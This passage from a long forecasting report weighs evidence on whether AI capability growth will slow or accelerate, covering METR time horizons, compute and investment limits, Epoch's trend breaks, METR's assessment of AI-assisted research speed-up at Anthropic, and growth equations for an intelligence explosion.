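Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 within days of the preprint, and METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours. By then METR had moved to a newer task suite, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same proportion brings it to five or six hours, about half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. Even METR's stricter estimate for Opus 4.6, which leaves out tasks with public content, was above seven hours.

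This is strong evidence against the single S-curve. It is weaker evidence against the combined model, which predicted no plateau until the second half of 2026. But the combined model followed METR's exponential until then, and Opus 4.6 was well above that exponential too. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 would have given a time horizon of about six and a half hours.

A real plateau might now be hard to recognise. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable, so if measured horizons stopped rising near that level, the limits of the task suite would be an obvious possible explanation. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could also bend the curve at shorter horizons, because models improving at a constant pace would move through it quickly and then appear to slow down.

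### Forecasts of flattening that came too early

Other fields have longer records of such forecasts. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander describes charts by the energy researcher A. E. Hoekstra that compare solar power with the projections in the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Year after year, the agency expected the amount of solar power added annually to stop growing, or even fall a little, but it kept growing at about the same rate. The agency was in effect making a level forecast of yearly installations each time, starting from a new, higher level.

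The United Nations made a similar mistake with falling birth rates. In countries where births were declining steadily, it repeatedly projected that the decline would soon slow, but the decline continued at the same pace. Alexander thinks it may have ended in South Korea in 2025, while births in Chile and Colombia were still falling. Birth rates can't go below zero, so every such decline has to flatten eventually, but forecasters could infer very little from that limit about when it would happen.

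Like Erdil, Alexander chose cases that were failures, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They do show that a forecaster can be certain there is an eventual limit and still get the date wrong for years in a row.

Airspeed is the opposite case. The record for a jet aircraft has stood since 1976. Alexander suggests that a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted this without fitting any curve. They would have used evidence about engines and budgets, and the shape of the earlier speed curve would have added little.

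A third outcome is that growth slows but continues, as it has for the compute used in the largest AI training runs. In *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, Steinhardt calculated that if this compute kept growing tenfold a year, as it had from 2012 to 2018, a single experiment would require the whole world's hardware budget after six or seven more years. Growth did slow, but Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

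Someone who extended the old rate over the five years from 2020 would have predicted a 100,000-fold increase. The actual increase was about 3,000-fold, so this forecast would have been 32 times too high. A forecast that growth had stopped would have been 3,000 times too low.

The slowdown was also easy to overestimate. Steinhardt's figure of twofold annual growth came from comparing two record holders about a year apart, Megatron-Turing NLG at 1.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Google's PaLM at 2.53 × 10²⁴. The largest known training run in Epoch's data is now xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. That is about 200 times PaLM's figure in a little over three years, which is again about fivefold growth a year.

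Steinhardt thinks growth often slows but continues when it meets resistance, and that an S-curve works best when there is an obvious limit, such as 100% on a test. Training compute fits this description well.

### How long developers can keep buying more compute

AI companies have been able to expand their compute faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total was growing about threefold.

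If two companies start with 20% of the total and their share grows by a third each year, it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% after five. They can then grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch calculates that to keep up fourfold growth beyond that point, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

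The money is already getting tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that spending on buildings and equipment at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors to keep building at this pace.

Construction takes longer at each step up as well. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates these delays between planning an expansion and using it:

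| Bottleneck | Investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in the size of a computing cluster adds roughly a year of delay. Investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so longer delays also slow their decisions. Epoch calculates that one company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 on the existing trend, but only around 2035 with these delays.

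The slowdown had hardly begun by late 2026. The lead-time calculation assumed OpenAI's stock of compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The longest delays, those for new chip factories, are still to come.

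Growth in the world's chip supply has already slowed once. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Training compute has also grown because developers have trained leading models for about 1.4 times as long each year, but run length has a fairly clear limit. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers used even more chips at once.

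Growing demand from users could either sustain AI progress or slow it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tentatively estimates that the amount of text people want AI systems to process is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to process it is growing 3.4-fold. A shortage would raise prices and attract investment in chips, but it would also give companies a reason to move chips from training to serving customers.

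Epoch AI's forecasts differ. Its *AI in 2030* argues that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all feasibly keep growing exponentially until 2030. It names nervous investors, strict regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown. Saying that growth could continue until 2030 doesn't strictly contradict a slowdown from about 2028, but a forecaster has to decide whether continued growth or a slowdown is more likely.

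### Toby Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Even if compute keeps growing, developers may get less from it. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expects perhaps a small slowdown in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027.

Much of Ord's argument concerns reinforcement learning, which has driven recent gains. Developers at first used far less compute for it than for pre-training, the stage where a model first learns from a huge amount of text, so they could increase that compute very quickly for a while. Ord thinks there is room for roughly one more tenfold increase before reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, and then for another tenfold increase. After that, developers could increase it only as fast as they expanded their total compute.

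He also thinks benchmarks make progress look broader than it is. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and companies choose tasks they care about. Models can also score higher by using much more compute on each answer, and a benchmark that ignores cost doesn't show the extra compute. The time horizon could therefore keep rising through 2026 after progress elsewhere has slowed.

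In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord says that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues' figure was 90 times. On their formula, in which error falls as C^(−α), these figures correspond to an α of about 0.05 and 0.15. They differ so much mainly because a small change in α greatly changes the compute required. Neither figure alone implies that the curve will flatten. If compute keeps multiplying at a steady rate, the error keeps shrinking by a steady percentage. The argument for a slowdown also depends on compute becoming harder to multiply.

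Data may run short at around the same time. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that developers will exhaust the supply of natural text around 2029 and that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. At that pace, about six years' worth of recent scaling would take 20 to 25 years. The post also suggests that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already has, in which case it could not make up for weaker pre-training indefinitely.

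*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that progress would remain fast even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Better algorithms make compute about three times as effective each year, and better hardware adds a further factor of 1.4. Together they give a tenfold gain every 1.6 years.

Whether this reply works depends on what drives better algorithms. The model of Whitfill and colleagues can show how much is at stake. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months while training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold. If compute then slows down, the new doubling time depends on whether algorithms slow down with it:

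| Yearly growth in training compute | Doubling time if algorithms keep improving as before | Doubling time if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, as in recent years | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2.5-fold, like new chip capacity since 2024 | 9 months | 12 months |
| 1.4-fold, from better hardware alone | 13 months | 33 months |

Whitfill and colleagues use the assumption in the last column because they treat experiments as the bottleneck in research. None of the results is a plateau, since the horizon grows about 1.3-fold a year even in the worst case. But in that case, a forecast that extended the old trend would soon be far too high. Research could also yield less for the same effort as the easier ideas run out, which would lengthen every doubling time in the table.

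### Damping the trend

Business forecasters have a standard compromise between assuming no change and extending a trend in full. In a damped-trend forecast, the recent speed continues but loses a fixed share of itself in every period. If the speed is v and the share kept each year is φ, the total gain after n years is

v × (φ + φ² + … + φⁿ),

which approaches v × φ/(1 − φ). With φ at 0 this is a level forecast, and with φ at 1 it is a rate forecast.

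Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie introduced damped exponential smoothing in 1985, and it has done well in forecasting competitions. In the M4 competition, its overall error was about 9% below that of the seasonally corrected no-change forecast, compared with only about 3% below without damping. But most of the series in M4 had weak trends, so a method that partly ignored the trend had an advantage that it might not have with AI.

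The next table shows the earlier example with damping, using a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and an initial speed of three doublings a year.

| Share of speed kept each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Working year reached after | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (rate forecast) | 96 hours | 768 hours | 6,100 hours | 30 months | none |
| 95% | 87 hours | 565 hours | 3,400 hours | 33 months | 57 doublings away |
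| 80% | 63 hours | 240 hours | 695 hours | 52 months | 49,000 hours |
| 50% | 34 hours | 57 hours | 74 hours | never | 96 hours |

The 95% row roughly matches the history of training compute, where growth fell from tenfold to fivefold a year over seven or eight years. On a logarithmic scale, that is a 30% loss of speed, or a little under 5% a year. A single case is weak evidence for a forecast. Damping of that size would delay a horizon of one working year by only about three months, compared with almost two years in the 80% row.

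We can't get the right share from METR's record, because that would require estimating acceleration, and those estimates are noisy. If we took the shortening doubling times at face value, the share would be above 100%.

The inputs are a better basis for choosing when to start damping. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until February 2028, and its growth then slows by 20% each year. It would reach one working year after 31 months, one month later than without damping, and 100 working years after 83 months instead of 56.

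## Has the rate of AI progress itself risen?

Measurements since 2024 mostly suggest that AI progress has sped up, whereas a damped forecast assumes that it will slow down. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year from December 2021 to April 2024, and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025. If that change is real, a single line fitted to the whole record will forecast too little progress, and if the rate is still rising, so will a line fitted only to the data since April 2024.

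### How Epoch found the break

Epoch scored 149 models and kept the 17 that had the highest score so far when they came out. It then fitted two straight lines that had to meet:

ECI = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t*)

Here t* is the date of the break, b is the yearly gain before it, and b + c is the yearly gain after it. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for the break, and 8 April 2024 gave the closest fit.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra parameters. Epoch checked this with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises both poor fit and each added parameter, so a lower score is better. The single line scored 48.8 and the two lines 43.6, which favours the break by a factor of e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5. But 17 points are very few for a model with four parameters, and applying the usual small-sample correction to Epoch's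 figures lowers the factor to about 4, which is decent evidence of a change in speed but far from proof.

Epoch also drew thousands of random samples from its data and repeated the fit on each. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for its date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The same method applied to METR's time horizon gave a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting about six months later. So some speed-up seems likely, but its size and date are much less certain.

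### One step or continuing acceleration?

Epoch AI at first compared a model with one break, which allows only two rates of progress, with just a straight line. In April 2026, it tested eight curve shapes, including several that keep getting steeper, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index made from WeirdML. Epoch used the earlier part of the record to predict the next six months with each curve, then added one more data point to that earlier part and repeated the test.

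For the first three measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. This only weakly supports the idea of a single step, because several curves with continuing acceleration also predicted well.

Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML. It suggests the reason is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers have targeted those subjects, so progress may have sped up much less elsewhere.

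Later data slightly favor a single step in speed over a smooth acceleration. If Epoch's two speeds were points on a smooth curve, the speed was rising by about 3.6 points a year each year, since the midpoints of the two periods are about two years apart. The ECI should then have gained an average of about 17.5 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, but Epoch AI found a straight line with a slope of 14. The evidence is weak because Epoch's 90% interval for the speed after April 2024 runs from 13 to 18, which includes both figures.

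By Epoch's figures, models without reasoning gain 6 points a year, less than the 8.3 points a year that the best models gained before reasoning models existed. This is possibly because developers moved their effort elsewhere. If so, comparing today's models with and without reasoning exaggerates how much reasoning added.

A single step up in the rate could also be temporary. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute. Ord's argument for a slowdown is similar.

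The step may also have been partly an artifact of measurement. Lewis suspects that the ECI and the time horizon share a measurement problem, and notes that the choice of benchmarks depends substantially on the models themselves. Test-makers write new tests with current systems in mind, so the tests of 2025 may have suited reasoning models especially well. The WeirdML result fits this explanation, but it also fits a real speed-up in the areas that developers trained for.

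### Cyber tasks double faster too

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of their doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raises the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold per year.

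AISI made these estimates only three months apart and from largely the same history, so they don't show that progress sped up during those three months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the second estimate covers the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024, at 80% reliability and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. If the first estimate covered a longer period, the second's later start date would account for some of the drop.

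Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI considers it unclear whether they belong to a new, faster trend. That caution seems right, since two models can't establish a trend, but their results make it hard to dismiss the 4.7-month figure as the product of a speedup that has already ended.

### The time horizon runs out of tasks

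METR's time horizon, the natural measure to check for a further speed-up in 2026, no longer measures the newest models reliably. The speed-up would appear in values above 16 hours, which is the range METR warns about.

The problem was already visible in late 2025. In the copy of METR's data that Epoch AI used, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. The upper end is more than four times the estimate, compared with 1.8 times for o3, which came out seven months earlier. When a suite has few long tasks, a model's successes show that it can do at least that much, but give little evidence of how much more it could do.

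Joel Becker of METR told reporters that the staff were "increasingly nervous about the measurements", referring to the very wide interval for Opus 4.6. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* adds that organisations like METR struggle to find hard enough tasks. The measured horizon could therefore stall even while progress sped up.

### The start date sets the size of the speed-up

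Anthropic's own index, the AECI, gives more detail on 2026. Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which put the model about five months ahead of the trend.

How much faster progress had become depends on when the faster period began. Suppose a model is d points above an old trend with a slope of v points a year, and the new trend started k years before the model. The new speed divided by the old speed is then

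1 + d / (v × k).

With Mythos's figures, the ratio is 1.85 if the start is six months earlier and 4.2 if it is seven weeks earlier. According to the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's ratio also varied, from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on how the company placed the break.

One very good model can't show whether Anthropic had sped up. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out a little later, was only 1.0 point above the old line, within the margin of error. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos and didn't move the frontier, so its score isn't good evidence of a return to the old pace. Answering the question required results from more of Anthropic's strongest models, including those it had not released.

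### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got data on such models, but not unrestricted access to them. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

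The blogger thezvi reproduces the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems). METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. The next table compares this with other estimates, including two from the system cards (technical documents) that Anthropic publishes with its models.

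| Estimate | New speed relative to old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| METR staff's overall judgment | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

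*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the 1.4 and the range from 1.1 to 2.9. That range matters more than the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 because it includes 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had hardly accelerated. The interval leaves that result out, so on its own it makes the speed-up look more certain than it is. Still, most of the estimates are well above 1, even though METR's researchers had thought a large speed-up would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress relies on ever more compute.

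A speed-up after October 2025 would also be evidence against a single step, because it would come about 18 months after Epoch's break and the arrival of reasoning models could not by itself explain it.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation to AI assistance, did not cause the speed-up. Other possible causes remain, such as better data or ideas that researchers would have had anyway. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic similarly credited human work for the jump to Mythos Preview.

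If Anthropic's speed rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9. Without the additional AI help, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its old speed, so the help multiplies its speed by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. AI already helped a little before October 2025, so its full effect would be somewhat larger.

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double their estimate for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into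 their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

But the two figures can both be roughly right. Suppose AI speeds up 40% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest as slow as before, for instance because people have to wait for training runs to finish. The work then takes 0.6 + 0.4/12, or 63%, of the original time, so the company progresses 1.6 times as fast. Speeding up that 40% even more would add little, because the company could reach at most 1/0.6, or 1.7, times its original speed unless AI also took over some of the remaining 60%.

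### One company's speed and the whole field's

When METR included models from other companies, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One reason may be that Anthropic's models had been improving more slowly than the best models overall. In Epoch's public scores, Anthropic's best model went from 126.6 points in February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) to 146.4 in September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), or 12.5 points a year. The best score from any company rose by about 15.5 points a year in roughly the same period, and GPT-5 had reached 150 before Sonnet 4.5 came out.

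Anthropic was therefore behind the leaders and improving more slowly than the frontier. If AECI and ECI points are comparable, 1.9 times Anthropic's old speed is about 24 points a year, which is only 1.5 times the frontier's old speed. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons it might be overstating the acceleration. Some of the apparent acceleration may be one company catching up and then taking the lead.

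A total can also speed up when none of its parts do. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from AI companies' revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he counts, which exclude Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total grew faster. A frontier made up of each period's best model can likewise steepen when a faster-improving company takes the lead, but it stops steepening once that company is in front.

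For forecasting AI in general, 1.4 seems a better starting point than 1.9. The higher figure is more relevant to forecasts about Anthropic, or about what happens inside a company that relies heavily on its own models.

### Why public models show a smaller change

The latest points in METR's analysis are unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express reports that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR added newer unreleased models from the company.

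thezvi grants that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. In his view, the internal models rule that story out.

A constant delay between training and release hides a speed-up only temporarily. If every model came out three months late, the public line would have the same slope as the internal one, shifted three months later. But a lengthening delay flattens the public line. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 24 points a year while the delay grows from one month to four. The public would see only nine months of progress that year, or 18 points. A forecaster who tracks only releases would mistake the change in release policy for slower progress.

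This is a particular problem for Epoch's figure of 14 points a year, which describes what people outside the companies can use. That is the right quantity for many forecasts, but it is a late and possibly distorted measure of how fast the companies' research is moving.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to combine it, and METR's team disagreed about parts of it.

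Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the removals in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

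In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI sped up its researchers' work significantly, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was not false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speed-up of about 1.3.

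The August estimate also affected policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its report is also more detailed than anything outsiders had before. But the most persuasive evidence may be in the part Anthropic removed, and outsiders can't tell whether that evidence would convince them.

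### OpenAI's research tasks

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam thinks AI's level has risen but its rate of improvement has not. He wrote this in September, before METR published its assessment. His most interesting evidence is an OpenAI chart showing how often the company's models complete its own research tasks without human help, with the tasks grouped by how long they would take a person.

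Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes for January to July 2026, and July's results were similar to the average for the period.

Naam compares OpenAI's research horizon with much longer horizons on benchmarks. METR estimated an 80% horizon of three hours for Mythos Preview. Converting ECI points into doublings gives about 4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times the research horizon, and 11 hours for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The scenario *AI 2027* had also projected 11 hours for July 2026, which is 44 times the research horizon. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he grants that the tasks differ.

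Part of this gap may arise because the organisations time different people. METR's human times are for newcomers to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers on one small set of tasks. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, that difference could explain most of a 16-fold gap. Whatever its cause, a constant gap affects only the level of progress.

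The flat results from January to July are only weak evidence about the rate. If the horizon had doubled every four months, July's figure would have been about 1.7 times the period's average, or 25 minutes instead of 15. A chart that groups tasks into broad ranges of length could obscure a difference of that size. The tasks may also have changed, since researchers who find that a model has improved are likely to give it harder problems and vaguer instructions. That would keep the success rate down even as the model gets better. METR avoids this problem by giving successive models the same tasks, which researchers at OpenAI presumably don't do in their daily work.

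METR's assessment only partly answers Naam's claim about the rate. It provides evidence, from data Naam could not have seen, that one company's models have been improving faster on well-specified tasks. It didn't cover OpenAI, so it can't explain the flat chart.

It also doesn't address his point that real research is harder than benchmarks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by the reporters Chan and Huamani, describes METR's warning that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, not to messier work. METR also says the AECI has sometimes erred in the other direction, growing more slowly than AI's real-world effects. A direct test would need a long series of results on a fixed set of messy research tasks, and nobody has published one yet.

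Naam and METR also agree that AI at Anthropic mostly works with people rather than on its own. Naam notes that in Anthropic's chart, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic may therefore have almost doubled the speed of its research while people still directed nearly all of it.

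## What follows if the acceleration is extended?

If AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, better AI should speed up its research further, which should produce better AI sooner, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) identifies several parts of AI development that could feed back in this way. In the classic version, AI improves only the software, so nobody has to wait for new chips or factories.

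Capability data are too noisy to show how strongly progress is accelerating, let alone whether the acceleration will last. A forecaster who knows the cause of the acceleration can also reason from that. But if the cause is AI helping researchers improve AI, the result could be anything from a brief spurt to an explosion, depending on how much each improvement helps them find the next one.

### The growth equation

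Many models of the loop come down to one equation, which Ord takes as his starting point:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much faster progress gets as AI improves:

- If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed. A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed. The doubling time stays the same, which means exponential growth.
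- If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. Doublings get shorter, and A becomes infinite at a definite date.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In *AI 2027*'s timelines model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so it is an example of the third case, with r at about 1.15.

Economists often assume that technology improves at a speed proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour. λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, L is the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run. When A measures efficiency and the stock of chips is fixed, L rises in proportion to A. The exponent on A is then r = 1 + λ − β, so progress explodes if λ is larger than β.

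Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in the intelligence of AI. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

### Between exponential and infinite growth

Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge because it requires r to be exactly 1. Ord replies that this conclusion depends heavily on the choice of formula, and nothing guarantees that the speed is a power of A. If the speed is proportional to A log A instead, A eventually outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite. That could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, for instance because they learned from one another. Ord still considers this a narrow possibility in the continuous equation, since duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could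 easily rule it out.

The table shows the factor by which A has grown under four versions of the equation. All four start at the same speed, at which exponential growth would double A every year. The last row uses natural logarithms and starts from A = 2.72.

| Speed proportional to | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A^0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
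| A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| A^1.5 | 2.3 | 10.6 | infinite after 2.9 years | – |
| A log A | 2.7 | 20 | 1,100 | 3.3 million |

After two years the A log A curve is ahead of the A^1.5 curve, although only the A^1.5 curve is about to become infinite. Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited period can't show whether a process will explode.

The plain acceleration formula, y₀ + vt + ½at², also stays finite at every date when y is a logarithm. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, which is faster than exponential growth.

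We can apply that formula to the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026. The 10% rule implies a starting speed of 2.85 doublings a year, which initially rises at a rate of 0.85 doublings a year, per year. If that acceleration stays constant, the horizon reaches a working year after 24 months, compared with 22 under the 10% rule. After three years, it is 64,000 hours, compared with 45 million under the rule. The forecasts differ so much by then because the acceleration also keeps rising under the 10% rule.

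David Orban's *Jolting Technologies* (2025) is about how to detect a rising acceleration, or "jolt". Its simulated data can show that a detection method works, but not that AI progress is jolting. Orban leaves that question until suitable long-run data exist. METR's series is far too short to answer it. With 11 models over 2.7 years and the noise assumed earlier, the standard error of the estimated jolt would be nearly five times the jolt that the 10% rule implies.

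### How long one trip around the loop takes

In the growth equation, AI improves continuously and immediately puts each gain to use. In practice, developers have to design, train and test each system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

If generation time can't fall below some minimum, however short, then only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite, no matter how large the improvements are. A can become infinite only if generation times shrink quickly enough for an unlimited number of them to fit into a finite period, as in the earlier geometric series. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

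Shrinking doubling times are not enough either, because they can occur with a fixed generation time if each generation brings a larger improvement than the last. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

He thinks it highly unlikely that these times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can improve the software around a model in seconds, but better pre-training takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

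Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Progress would begin as an exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI shortened the generation time. Once that time stopped shrinking, progress would continue as a much faster exponential before levelling off. In that case, extending the acceleration would work for a while and then give forecasts that are far too high. A forecast based on the new, faster rate would then do better.

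### Forethought's estimates of the returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the strength of the feedback loop from the history of algorithms. Its example is an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such researchers.

If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in six weeks. If the number of papers keeps rising by half with each doubling, the doublings keep getting shorter, and progress becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much research as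 the last.

Forethought measures this with the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. It calls this number r, but this report calls it R because r is already the exponent in the growth equation. Progress accelerates if R is above 1. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the exponent is r = 2 − 1/R.

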